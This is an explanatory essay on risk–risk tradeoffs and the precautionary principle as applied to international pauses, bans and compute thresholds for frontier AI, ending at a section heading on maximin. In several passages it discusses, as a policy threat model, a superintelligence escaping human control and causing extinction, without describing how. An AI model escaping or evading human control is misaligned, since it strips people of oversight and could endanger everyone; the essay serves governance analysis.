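# Risk–risk tradeoffs and precaution in international AI governance

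## What risk–risk analysis asks about international limits on AI

Risk–risk analysis is a way of judging policies that lower one danger but may raise another. Scholars of health and environmental regulation in the United States developed it from about 1980 onward, after noticing that protective rules often had dangerous side effects. It also applies to proposed international agreements under which states would stop, slow or restrict work on the most capable AI systems. Supporters of such limits want to prevent a catastrophe, such as a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work) that nobody can control. But an agreement strong enough to prevent that could also delay medical advances or technology that would protect people from other threats, and it could give unusual powers to whoever enforces it.

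AI development is risky both with and without international limits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette, as other writers have. The operation could kill the patient at once, but the untreated disease carries a small daily risk that keeps adding up. Without superintelligence, he points out, about 170,000 people die every day, and humanity stays exposed to other threats to its survival. The comparison rules out arguments that count the deaths on only one path, but it doesn't settle how likely superintelligence is to be fatal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* Bostrom is answering, regard death on the operating table as almost certain, and a patient who believed that would refuse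 the surgery however ill they were.

Proposals for international limits come in roughly four kinds. A halt stops the training of new frontier systems, either for a set time (a pause) or with no end date (a ban). *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists separate questions for a short pause and a long moratorium, including how far a halt needs to be international. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty of unlimited duration. Compute thresholds forbid training runs above an agreed amount of computing power. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would back such a threshold with technical containment, a system for tracing computing resources, and regulators with power to act, borrowing from nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons control. Restricted access allows development but limits who can obtain the results. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*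 (2025) lists export controls on sensitive capabilities, and protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft serves the same end. Coordinated pacing is the mildest kind. In Bostrom's example, the United States and China are about equally advanced in AI, and both suspend large training runs for a finite period while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

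### Four types of countervailing risk

Much of the vocabulary of risk–risk analysis comes from *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book of case studies from the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis. The target risk is the danger policymakers set out to reduce, and a countervailing risk is a danger their policy creates or increases. When reducing one risk raises another, policymakers face a risk–risk tradeoff. Graham and Wiener sort countervailing risks by whether they are of the same kind as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people.

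If the answer to both questions is yes, the result is a risk offset. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, gives the example of fuel-economy standards: a car that burns less petrol is cheaper to run, so people drive more and use up part of the saving. A risk substitution is a new kind of danger to the same people. The same standards led to smaller cars, in which drivers were more likely to die in a crash. In a risk transfer, the same kind of danger falls on different people, as when a well-organised neighbourhood fights off a waste incinerator and it is built in a place with less political influence. In a risk transformation, both the kind of danger and the people affected change. For example, cleaning up a toxic waste site protects residents from exposure but puts the cleanup workers at risk of injury.

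The cleanup example comes from Wiener's *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (1998). He cautions that the workers would have run some risk in whatever other job they took, so only the difference between that risk and the risk of cleanup work counts as a countervailing risk. By the same rule, someone who objects that an AI treaty would concentrate power has to compare that with the concentration of power expected without the treaty, when a few companies or governments reach superintelligence first.

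### Regulation as medical treatment

The main comparison in that 1998 article is with iatrogenic injury, meaning injury caused by medical treatment. Wiener relies on a study of more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State, in which researchers found that 3.7 per cent of hospital stays produced such an injury and that 14 per cent of the injuries were fatal. If the rest of the country resembled New York, hospital care killed over 150,000 Americans a year, more than road and workplace accidents combined. Wiener does not conclude that people should avoid hospitals, and he rejects "do no harm" as too strict a rule for regulators. He wants them to maximise the difference between the risk they remove and the risk they add, taking into account the cost of assessing those risks.

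Most of the injuries in the New York study, 72.3 per cent, did not come from physician error. Wiener mainly blames fragmentation, in which one part of the hospital does not know what another part is doing. Government agencies have the same problem when one agency's rule has side effects that another agency is responsible for. An international body with a mandate to prevent AI catastrophe would have it too, because harm to patients who went without a new drug, or to citizens under an inspectorate's surveillance, would be other bodies' responsibility.

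Wiener also uses the hospital to separate countervailing risks from costs. A hospital with unlimited money and staff would still harm some patients with the drugs it gave them, and that harm is a countervailing risk. Deciding whom to treat first when money is short is a separate problem, triage. He puts income lost through regulation in that category, even though poorer people tend to die younger. But he counts lost protection as a countervailing risk, for example if a ban on asbestos removes the best lining for car brakes and more people die on the road. On this reading, a recession caused by an AI treaty would be a cost of the treaty, while the absence of a vaccine that AI would have helped invent would be a countervailing risk. The distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since recessions also delay vaccines, but it stops critics from counting the same loss twice.

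Wiener and Bostrom both use medical analogies. Wiener compares regulation to a treatment with side effects, while Bostrom compares superintelligence to a treatment and a pause to keeping the patient waiting for it. A limit on AI fits both descriptions, which is a good reason not to base a conclusion on either analogy.

Esty reports that environmentalists saw some proposals for risk analysis as a covert way to deregulate, and feared that analysts would undervalue whatever they could not price. He answered that these complaints concern how people carry out the analysis, and that tradeoffs occur whether or not anyone writes them down. Wiener thinks three decades of risk regulation almost certainly did more good than harm, and he suspects that advocates exaggerate some tradeoffs. The environmentalists' worry also applies to AI, because a company that wants no limits has an incentive to list as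 many of their harmful side effects as it can. One safeguard is to count the limits' side benefits as well.

### Weighing the risks and escaping the tradeoff

In the lecture slides *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation*, Wiener (2014) writes rival decision rules as quantities to maximise. ΔTR is the reduction in the target risk, ΔCR is the increase in countervailing risks, ΔAB is the ancillary benefits (the policy's reductions in other risks), and C is the cost.

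| Decision rule | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| Precaution without qualification | ΔTR |
| Narrow cost–benefit analysis | ΔTR − C |
| Risk tradeoff analysis | ΔTR − ΔCR |
| Full portfolio analysis | ΔTR − ΔCR + ΔAB − C |

A countervailing risk can change the right choice even when it is smaller than the reduction in the target risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict treaty lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 10 percentage points but raises the chance of other catastrophes by 6, while a looser treaty lowers the first by 8 and raises the second by 1. A government that looks only at the reduction in the target risk (ΔTR) would pick the strict treaty, for a net gain of 4 points, although the looser one has a net gain of 7. Real cases are much harder because nobody has such numbers for AI, and because the risks may differ in kind, in timing and in whom they harm. Wiener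 would stop tracing side effects once further analysis would not improve the decision enough to justify the effort and delay.

Graham and Wiener prefer "risk-superior" options, which lower both risks at once, to weighing one risk against the other. Car airbags are the standard example. According to figures Wiener cites from the American road-safety regulator, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives by 1997 and killed 32 children. Weakening or disconnecting the airbags would save some children, but some adults would die. That is a move along what Graham and Wiener call the risk protection frontier, the best combinations of protection a society can get with its existing means. Putting children in the back seat and fitting airbags that adjust to the passenger's size push the frontier outward, so that more adults and more children survive.

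Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, condenses the method into three steps: confront the whole set of risks that a decision affects, compare them, and then look for a risk-superior move. The method is necessary because each attempt to manage one risk shifts several others, a condition he calls the "multirisk world." He usually also wants regulators to learn as they go, through periodic reviews and revisions. He makes an exception for dangers that could end civilisation, because nobody would be left to apply the lesson. He finds the case for advance precautions strongest for these dangers, but still insists on checking whether a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe.

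### The precautionary principle in two forms

Precaution in advance is usually called the precautionary principle. It grew out of German environmental law in the 1970s, and its wording varies from one treaty to the next. Under the weak form, lack of scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone protective measures. The best-known version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), under which states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where damage could be serious or irreversible. Governments can still weigh costs, and are expected to, since the principle covers only "cost-effective" measures.

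The strong form of the precautionary principle bars an activity that might cause serious harm until someone shows it to be safe. The World Charter for Nature (UN General Assembly, 1982) required proponents of risky activities to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage to nature, and added that "where potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed". In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) says that the strongest versions of the principle are distinguished by placing this burden of proof on whoever creates the risk.

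The weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle lead to different demands for AI. Under the weak form, a government cannot refuse to discuss a compute threshold merely because experts disagree about whether people could control a superintelligence. It may still refuse because the threshold would cost too much or achieve too little. Under the strong form, no laboratory may train a frontier system until it has shown the system to be safe, and disagreement among experts counts against the laboratory. Neither form mentions countervailing risks. A critic could apply the strong form to the treaty itself and demand proof that enforcing the treaty will never serve a tyranny. This leaves the strong form open to Sunstein's objection, in *Paralyzing Principle*, that precaution against every risk forbids every step.

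### Fourteen ways a pause could go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could have bad effects besides delaying the benefits of superintelligence. He does not sort them, but we can sort them using Graham and Wiener's two questions once we specify the target risk and who is exposed to it. Here the target risk is a catastrophe from superintelligence that its makers deploy before they can control it, and everyone alive is exposed to it.

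| Possible bad effect | Type |
|---|---|
| The pause comes too early, looks pointless, and uses up the willingness to pause later | Offset |
| Badly designed rules replace real safety work with box-ticking | Offset; the added bureaucracy is a cost |
| Development continues underground or in less cooperative states | Offset |
| An exemption for national security moves AI into the military | Substitution (coups, concentrated power, destructive uses); offset (less competent safety work) |
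| Calls for a pause go unheeded, no catastrophe follows, and the people who gave warning lose credibility | None |
| The campaign draws attention to AI's strategic value and sharpens rivalry between states | None |
| Parties to an agreement cheat, or accuse one another of cheating and come into conflict | Offset (cheating); substitution (conflict) |
| Recession and pessimism make people fight over a fixed stock of resources | Substitution (conflict); the recession is a cost |
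| The world stays exposed for longer to existing AI and to other dangers that better AI could have reduced | Substitution, in part transformation |
| The apparatus that enforces the pause pushes the world towards totalitarian rule | Substitution |
| Hardware and algorithms keep improving, and AI leaps ahead when the pause ends | Offset |
| Agitation for a pause radicalises some people and polarises politics | None |
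| AI companies and their allies close ranks and sideline safety researchers | None |
| A short pause hardens into a permanent ban | Transformation |

Offsets are the most common type, and in principle the easiest to judge, because the gain and the loss are in the same unit. A pause that drives some laboratories underground, for example, can be judged by whether it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe on balance. Research that moves abroad is also an offset, because a superintelligence built outside the treaty area threatens the same people as one built inside it. It would be a transfer if the danger were local, like smoke from an incinerator. The table has no transfers because a danger to everybody can be shifted only to people who are not yet born. If AI leaps ahead after a two-year pause, the leap endangers much the same population that the pause protected. After a fifty-year pause, it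 would endanger mostly other people and so would be a transfer.

Time also complicates the entry about longer exposure. Bostrom argues elsewhere in the paper that the old, the sick and the poor have most to gain from an early launch, partly because many of them cannot wait. Suppose a pause makes superintelligence safer for a healthy twenty-year-old, but in the meantime a woman of eighty dies of a disease that superintelligence would have cured. This is a transformation, because both the kind of danger and the person it falls on have changed. The permanent ban is less clearly a transformation. Most of the loss would fall on later generations, but it counts as a risk only for someone who thinks that missing a very great good is a danger in the same sense as suffering a harm.

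Four entries on Bostrom's list fit none of the types because they come from arguing for a pause and could happen without one: lost credibility, sharper rivalry, radicalised activists and an industry that closes ranks. If the campaign for a pause counts as the policy, lost credibility and sidelined researchers become offsets, while violence and international rivalry are mainly substitutions. But the campaign against a pause should then be treated the same way, and Bostrom's list has no entries for the harm that campaign could do.

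Bostrom lists fourteen mechanisms and calls them plausible, but he gives no probabilities for them. He also mentions possible good side effects, such as more money for safety research. The total of fourteen is not very informative, because some of the mechanisms exclude each other. For example, a campaign that everyone ignores would not lead to a permanent ban.

Other risks trade off against each other, depending on how strictly a ban is enforced. If an international prohibition is loosely enforced, work continues in covert programmes and in states that refuse to join. Strict global enforcement would prevent this but, as Bostrom says, raise the risk that the ban becomes permanent or that the enforcers become oppressive. He does see one advantage over a national moratorium, since an international prohibition with effective verification and no military exemption might keep AI from moving into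 the armed forces.

In Graham and Wiener's terms, these are mostly moves along the frontier. Two of his other sketches come closer to being risk-superior. One is the short mutual suspension with inspectors. In the other, a developer that is ahead of its competitors uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, which requires no enforcement regime and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, so it is unclear how much safety either arrangement would add.

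Three of the dangers would remain even if a pause worked as its designers hoped, with no cheating and no leap forward at the end. They are stagnation (the recession and the permanent ban), concentrated power (the militarised projects and the enforcement apparatus) and forgone defence, meaning the loss of technology that mainly protects, such as tools that find and repair software flaws. Better treaty design can shrink the offsets so that a pause does what its supporters want. Whether the pause is worth having still depends on these three dangers, and measuring AI risk alone will not show how serious they are. Each also has a counterpart without limits. The first company or government to build a superintelligence could gain more power than any inspectorate, and attackers can also use tools that find software flaws.

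## The case against the precautionary principle, and the replies

The strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every activity that might cause serious harm. If AI development and the limits on it could both cause serious harm, the principle forbids both. Sunstein, an American law professor, made this objection in 2003, with examples from medicine, food and energy.

### Why the strong form forbids every option

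Sunstein attacks a demanding version of the strong form, which requires governments to regulate even if the evidence of harm is speculative and regulation is expensive. He adds a minimal threshold of scientific plausibility, so that one person's wild claim is not enough to require regulation.

He then points out that regulation can also kill people. Sometimes it takes away a benefit. Long testing before a drug goes on sale protects patients from bad drugs, but other patients may die waiting for a good drug to be approved. Sometimes regulation leads people to use a substitute that is also dangerous. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. When American officials considered cutting the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10, estimates of the lives saved ranged from about five to over a hundred a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection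 Agency warned that the cost of removing arsenic had already closed some water companies, whose customers had then dug wells with even worse water.

The evidence for these side effects is uncertain, but so is the evidence for the original danger, and under the strong form of the principle uncertainty does not justify allowing a risk. The principle therefore forbids both the regulation and the regulated activity. It also forbids leaving things as they are and every compromise, because each carries some possible risk. Sunstein (2010) writes in *Au-delà du principe de précaution* that the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". His clearest example is ground-level ozone. It may cause deaths, but there is also evidence that it protects people from skin cancer and cataracts, so the strong form requires both strict control and no control.

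Sunstein objects that the precautionary principle gives no guidance at all, which is different from the more common complaint that precaution costs too much. Someone who fears that endless precautions would make a country poor could invoke the principle against that poverty.

Applied to AI, the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids both the training runs and a treaty to stop them, and a compute threshold between the two carries some of each risk. A policy of openness fails the same test, though opponents of AI limits sometimes cite Sunstein in support of it. His argument does not show which risk is larger.

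### Why the principle still seems to give guidance

If the strong form forbids everything, it is odd that so many people find it useful. Sunstein's explanation is that they apply it to some risks and overlook the rest. He allows that some do this on purpose, such as European farmers who invoke precaution to keep out American competitors with genetically modified crops. Otherwise he blames five habits of mind:

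- Loss aversion: people mind a loss more than they value an equal gain, so the harm a new drug might do weighs more with them than the cures it might bring.
- Belief in a benevolent nature: people assume that danger comes mainly from human interference.
- The availability heuristic: people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, and so worry about plane crashes more than heat waves.
- Probability neglect: people think about how bad an outcome would be and forget to ask how likely it is.
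- System neglect: people look at one problem at a time and miss what a regulation does elsewhere.

Sunstein uses these biases to explain excessive fear of new technology, but with AI some of them could work the other way. Nobody has seen a superintelligence escape control, so the availability heuristic may make the danger seem too small. People also neglect probability when they dwell on the diseases that superintelligence might cure but don't ask how likely a safe launch is. In any case, a bias can explain why people hold a belief without making it false. The five biases are a good reason to list the risks on both sides, but they can't replace an estimate of how large those risks are.

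### Replies to the argument

Sunstein exempts the weak form from his attack, calling it "unobjectionable and important", since no sensible society waits for proof of harm before acting. He cites a poll in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly steps on global warming until everyone was sure it was a problem. The weak form rules out only one excuse for delay, lack of certainty about the harm, so it doesn't contradict itself, but it also settles very little. It applies to the dangers of an AI treaty as well, where uncertainty about whether an inspectorate would abuse its powers is no reason to postpone cheap safeguards against abuse.

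Sunstein suggests making the weak form more useful by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm would justify more research, stronger evidence would justify public disclosure, and still stronger evidence would justify controls. He also reports two intermediate versions of the principle from the legal scholar Richard Stewart. One calls for a margin of safety, which for AI might mean a compute threshold well below the level at which experts expect danger. The other requires the best available technology, which might mean that laboratories must use the best known safeguards unless they can show that there is no appreciable risk. These versions give guidance while imposing a moderate burden. However, evidence on AI may not arrive in stages, and if a system escapes control while a government is still at the disclosure stage, it will be too late to impose controls.

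The philosopher Daniel Steel defends a stronger position in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014). On his account, a usable version of the principle has to specify how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. He also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which means consistent and efficient. Consistency means that the version of the principle that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that governments should prefer the consistent precautions with the least harmful side effects.

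The consistency requirement answers many of Sunstein's cases because it allows a high threshold for harm. Suppose governments must restrict any activity that could plausibly kill a billion people. An uncontrollable superintelligence meets that threshold, but a two-year pause does not, even on the extreme assumption that superintelligence would have prevented every death in the world from the day of its launch. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, the pause would allow about 124 million deaths, well short of a billion, so the principle can recommend the pause without also forbidding it. On the same assumption, a ban longer than about sixteen years would allow more than a billion deaths and fail the consistency requirement. The efficiency requirement would then favour the shortest pause that gives the same protection.

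The test is harder to pass if a permanent worldwide tyranny also counts as a catastrophe, because a strict enforcement regime could plausibly lead to one. A supporter of the regime could raise the standard of evidence so that tyranny no longer meets it, but would then have to check that loss of control still does. If no precaution passes, a government needs a different kind of rule, such as maximin, under which it picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Steel therefore shows that precaution need not be paralysing, but not that it avoids paralysis in the case of AI.

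In *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002), Rascoff and Revesz accept that regulations have side effects but object that analysts look only for the bad ones. Stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust were meant to clean the air, but they also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Policies against greenhouse gases also reduce ordinary air pollution. Rascoff and Revesz see no convincing reason why such side benefits should be rarer than side harms. Because risk–risk analysts defined their method as a search for side harms, their results were bound to lean against regulation.

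They also describe how institutions made the bias worse. Agencies tended to ignore both the side harms and the side benefits of their rules. The White House office that reviewed the rules, and the courts, then raised only the harms. They propose that agencies analyse side benefits from the start, on the same terms as side harms.

Rascoff and Revesz's complaint about neglected side benefits does not refute Sunstein, who mentions such benefits in a footnote and cites their work. The strong form of the precautionary principle does not let benefits cancel harms, so a side benefit can't make a risky regulation acceptable under it. But the complaint does count against anyone who infers from "every option is risky" that "restriction is probably a mistake". Wiener's later formula for full portfolio analysis includes side benefits. For an AI treaty, these might include better protection of model weights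 against theft and more time for workers to adapt to automation.

### Putting both errors on one scale

Opponents of precaution have principles of their own. The proactionary principle, proposed by the philosopher Max More in the mid-2000s, protects the freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. The innovation principle comes from a European industry group, which has argued since 2013 that EU institutions should assess and address how each proposed rule would affect innovation. In a stronger version from 2019, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, urged governments not to let speculative worries hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Taken to the extreme, this version has the same defect as strong precaution, because a rule against any step that might destroy a great benefit would also forbid launching a system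 that might kill everyone who could enjoy it.

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, an economics working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Kaivanto (2025) argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible. A regulator can err by blocking a safe technology (a false positive) or by allowing a harmful one (a false negative). The precautionary principle emphasises false negatives, while the innovation principle emphasises false positives. Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of both require a complete count of the losses from both errors, so a regulator who does the count properly is following both.

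A simple version of the count needs three quantities. Let p be the probability that the technology is harmful, H the harm if a government mistakenly permits it, and B the benefit lost if the government mistakenly bans it. The expected loss from permitting is pH, and the expected loss from banning is (1 − p)B. Banning is better when

pH > (1 − p)B, which is the same as p > B/(B + H).

If H is 19 times B, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 per cent. A government that thought the probability of harm was 6 per cent should therefore restrict the technology, even though it is very likely safe. Strong precaution amounts to treating H as infinite, which makes the threshold zero. An equally strong innovation principle treats B as infinite, which makes the threshold 100 per cent. If both are infinite, the threshold is undefined, which corresponds to the paralysis Sunstein describes.

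So far the rule covers only a ban that works perfectly and whose only downside is the lost benefit. Suppose the ban also does some harm K and brings some side benefit A, whether or not the technology is dangerous. The threshold becomes (B + K − A)/(B + H). With H still at 19 times B and no side benefit, a K equal to B doubles the threshold to 10 per cent, and a K of nine times B raises it to 50 per cent. An analyst who counts K but forgets A, the error Rascoff and Revesz complain about, will set the threshold too high.

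### Where Kaivanto departs from the simple rule

The break-even rule takes p as given. Kaivanto instead models how a regulator responds to evidence, using signal detection theory, a set of methods for telling a faint signal from background noise. The regulator gets a reading from current research, which tends to be higher if the technology is harmful, and has to choose a cut-off above which to restrict. The best cut-off is the reading at which

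likelihood ratio = (1 − p)B / pH.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a harmful technology is to produce that reading than a safe one. If the research cannot distinguish harmful technologies from safe ones, the ratio is always 1 and the break-even rule applies again.

Once the research has some power to tell harmful technologies from safe ones, the framework allows three decisions instead of two. The regulator should restrict at once, which is how Kaivanto interprets weak precaution, only if the cut-off is so low that practically any reading would exceed it, and permit at once only if it is so high that practically none would. Otherwise the regulator should wait and monitor. Kaivanto measures the research's power by d′, the distance between the average readings for harmful and safe technologies, in standard deviations. The next table applies his formula to the case where H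 is 19 times B, with "practically any" defined by the margin he uses in his illustrations.

| Power of the research (d′) | Permit at once if p is below | Restrict at once if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 55% |
| 2 | 0.004% | 99% |

Better research makes it harder to justify permitting or prohibiting a product at once, because the regulator gains more by studying it first. This is sensible for a product that can be withdrawn, but much less so for a system whose first failure might leave no chance to recover. Kaivanto can add the value of waiting for better science to the loss from wrongly permitting, which makes the regulator more cautious. He also recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which firms test a product briefly and on a small scale, to limit the loss from wrongly permitting or wrongly prohibiting it.

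But he excludes general-purpose AI models from this. Their uses are so open-ended that nobody can list the possible errors, let alone estimate their costs, so he concludes that sandboxing such models would need a different theory. Since an international agreement would limit these systems, his reconciliation is more useful for tools like diagnostic software than for superintelligence. His insistence that governments work out the costs for each measure separately still applies. A compute threshold and an indefinite ban have different values of B and K, so the evidence could justify one but not the other.

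### Does international law already require precaution?

Some lawyers think states have less freedom to weigh these costs than economists suppose. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might cause human extinction. It bases this obligation on the precautionary principle, which it claims is a general principle of international law, and on the right to life, which in human rights law requires states to take active steps to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. Experts disagree about the probability of extinction but generally accept that it is above zero, and the harm would be irreversible, so on this argument states cannot use uncertainty as an excuse for doing nothing.

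The premise about general international law is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still dispute the precautionary principle's exact content. The United States has also resisted the principle. Sunstein quotes John Graham, co-author of *Risk vs. Risk*, who said in 2002, while in charge of White House regulatory review, that his government regarded a universal precautionary principle as mythical, "like a unicorn". A legal duty would be hard to enforce if the United States, home to many of the leading AI companies, did not recognise it.

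The obvious reply to critics who cite Sunstein is that the legal argument relies on the weak form of the principle. Druzin and colleagues define the principle as a rule against postponing preventive measures where delay could have irreversible consequences, and Sunstein does not object to such a rule. But this reply works only if the duty is modest. If any risk above zero obliges a state to act, then the risk that an AI treaty leads to tyranny obliges it to act too. Patients who would die waiting for a medicine that the treaty delayed also have a right to life. The argument may well establish that states must take the danger seriously and respond proportionately, but a disclosure law might satisfy that duty as well as a moratorium would.

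### Tegmark and Ball on the burden of proof

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it could proceed safely. The institute's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, defended the statement in a debate against Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write America's AI Action Plan. The debate was published as The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*.

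Tegmark wants AI companies to carry the burden of proof, as drug companies do. They would have to show independent experts that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. The requirements would be stricter for more dangerous systems, and translation software would face almost none. His main example is thalidomide, the morning-sickness drug that caused severe birth defects. He wrongly says it harmed over 100,000 American babies. In fact, the American regulator had refused to approve it and most of the victims were born elsewhere, which supports his argument better. He accepts that societies learned to make cars safe by trial and error, but thinks this method stops working when even one mistake would be unacceptable, as with hydrogen bombs.

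Ball puts the burden of proof on those who want a new licensing system. He argues that nobody can prove a negative. Aviation regulators ask for specific facts about a plane's parts, not proof that it will never crash, and nobody yet knows which facts would show that a general-purpose AI system is safe. He expects that established industries would use a licensing body to block useful systems that threatened jobs. He also fears that a ban would leave research in the hands of one officially approved group, which could itself be dangerous. Ball would rather rely first on lawsuits after harm occurs, and then on standards based on experience. But he concedes that lawsuits are a poor remedy for the largest disasters, because no company could pay the damages. He also supported a California law on catastrophic risks, SB 53, after new reasoning models convinced him that AI could help someone make a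 biological weapon.

The host, Liron Shapira, attributes Tegmark and Ball's disagreement to their different estimates of the probability of doom. Tegmark puts the probability of losing control at over 90 per cent if companies may legally launch superintelligence without safety standards. Ball puts the probability that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at about 0.01 per cent, although according to the introduction on The Cognitive Revolution, he later said he had made the number up on the spot. Under the break-even rule, Tegmark should favour restriction unless the lost benefit is more than nine times the harm. On Ball's number, restriction makes sense only if the harm is at least 9,999 times the lost benefit. The ratio could be that high if the harm is extinction and the lost benefit is a few years' delay, so Ball's low probability is not enough by itself to rule out restriction.

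Shapira predicts that Tegmark and Ball would want similar policies if they both put the chance of disaster at about 25 per cent. This is only partly convincing, because they also disagree about the other quantities in the rule. Tegmark thinks that controllable AI tools would deliver most of the benefits during a ban, and that waiting twenty years for superintelligence would be fine, so he considers the benefits lost to regulation (B) small. Ball considers them large because he thinks any legal definition of superintelligence would also cover systems people want. He also thinks that licensing would make rule by a small, unaccountable elite substantially more likely, so he considers the harm from regulation itself (K) large. With those values, he could agree that the chance of disaster is 25 per cent and still oppose licensing.

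Ball and Tegmark are closest to agreement on testing. Ball says he would gladly see a measurable safety threshold become standard if someone could formulate one, and Tegmark wants companies to formulate it themselves. The burden of proof matters most while no such threshold exists. Tegmark's rule would then bar a company from launching a system it can't show is safe, while Ball's would let the company launch unless the government can show the system is dangerous.

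## Choosing when every option could end in catastrophe

The break-even rule requires a probability of harm, but Tegmark's 90 per cent and Ball's 0.01 per cent are guesses. If nobody can do better than guess, governments know the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. This is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921. Some decision rules do not require probabilities. The best known, maximin, compares options only by their worst outcomes.

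### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

In his 2006 paper *A Core Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, to reformulate the precautionary principle. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes Gardiner's opening example. Option A leads to either $100 or a bullet, and option B leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, B is the better choice because a slap is better than a bullet. If the chance of the bullet were known to be one in ten million, A might be the better choice, so the example works only if the chooser does not know the odds.

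Gardiner does not recommend maximin for every choice of this kind. He takes three conditions from John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, and adds a fourth:

- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The chooser cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.
- All the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

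Gardiner thinks climate change meets these conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the world economy could manage the cost of stabilising emissions. Sunstein disputes the claim about cost, since following maximin on climate would probably raise energy prices enough to increase poverty and unemployment. *There is no core to precaution* rejects the whole project, arguing that no single decision rule captures precaution.

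An AI treaty could meet Gardiner's conditions if the worst it could do was delay some useful products. The guaranteed minimum would then be a world much like today's, and many people would rather keep that than gamble on superintelligence. But if the treaty could also lead to a permanent tyranny, the guaranteed minimum would be life under that tyranny. The second condition would then fail, because almost everyone cares a great deal about doing better than that. The third condition would still hold, because extinction is unacceptable, but the treaty would have an unacceptable outcome too. A government could still apply maximin, but it would no longer have Gardiner's reasons for trusting the answer.

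### An invented example

Suppose a government has to choose between a strict treaty and no treaty, and there are three possible situations: unrestricted AI would kill everyone, the treaty's enforcement regime would become a tyranny, or neither would happen. The losses in the table are invented, on a scale where extinction is 100 and the ordinary loss from having the treaty is 10.

| | Unrestricted AI would have been fatal | Treaty regime turns tyrannical | Otherwise | Worst loss | Largest regret |
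|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict treaty | 10 | 95 | 10 | 95 | 95 |
| No treaty | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 90 |

Maximin picks the treaty, because a loss of 95 is less bad than a loss of 100.

Minimax regret is the rule of choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best available choice. If AI would have been fatal, the best choice was the treaty, with a loss of 10, and having no treaty carries a regret of 90. If the treaty regime turns tyrannical, the best choice was no treaty, with no loss, and having the treaty carries a regret of 95. The rule therefore favors no treaty, because its maximum regret is 90 rather than 95.

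A government willing to use probabilities would compare expected losses. If the chance of tyranny is 5 per cent, the treaty's expected loss is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 95 = 14.25. Without a treaty, the expected loss is 100 times the chance that AI is fatal. The treaty is therefore better only if that chance exceeds 14.25 per cent.

Maximin and minimax regret give different answers here because the loss from tyranny is between 90 and 100. Below 90 both rules would recommend the treaty, and above 100 both would recommend against it. The width of this range equals the ordinary loss from the treaty, which affects the result under minimax regret but not under maximin.

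If the government decides that a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction, and raises the loss it assigns to tyranny from 95 to 105, the maximin choice switches from the treaty to no treaty. The expected-loss threshold rises only from 14.25 to 14.75 per cent. Under maximin, the decision depends entirely on which of the two outcomes is worse, and reasonable people disagree about that. An uncontrolled superintelligence might also keep people alive in misery, and a government that took this possibility seriously could reverse the ranking again.

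The table favors the treaty by assuming that it always prevents fatal AI. If a covert laboratory could build the fatal system anyway, the treaty's worst outcome is extinction after years of paying for the treaty. That is slightly worse than extinction without one, so maximin rejects the treaty even if it cuts the chance of extinction by nine-tenths. Phillips-Robins (2022) makes a similar point about pandemics in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*. No available policy rules out the worst case, so a government cannot use maximin to choose one.

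### How far Sunstein and Tokson would take maximin

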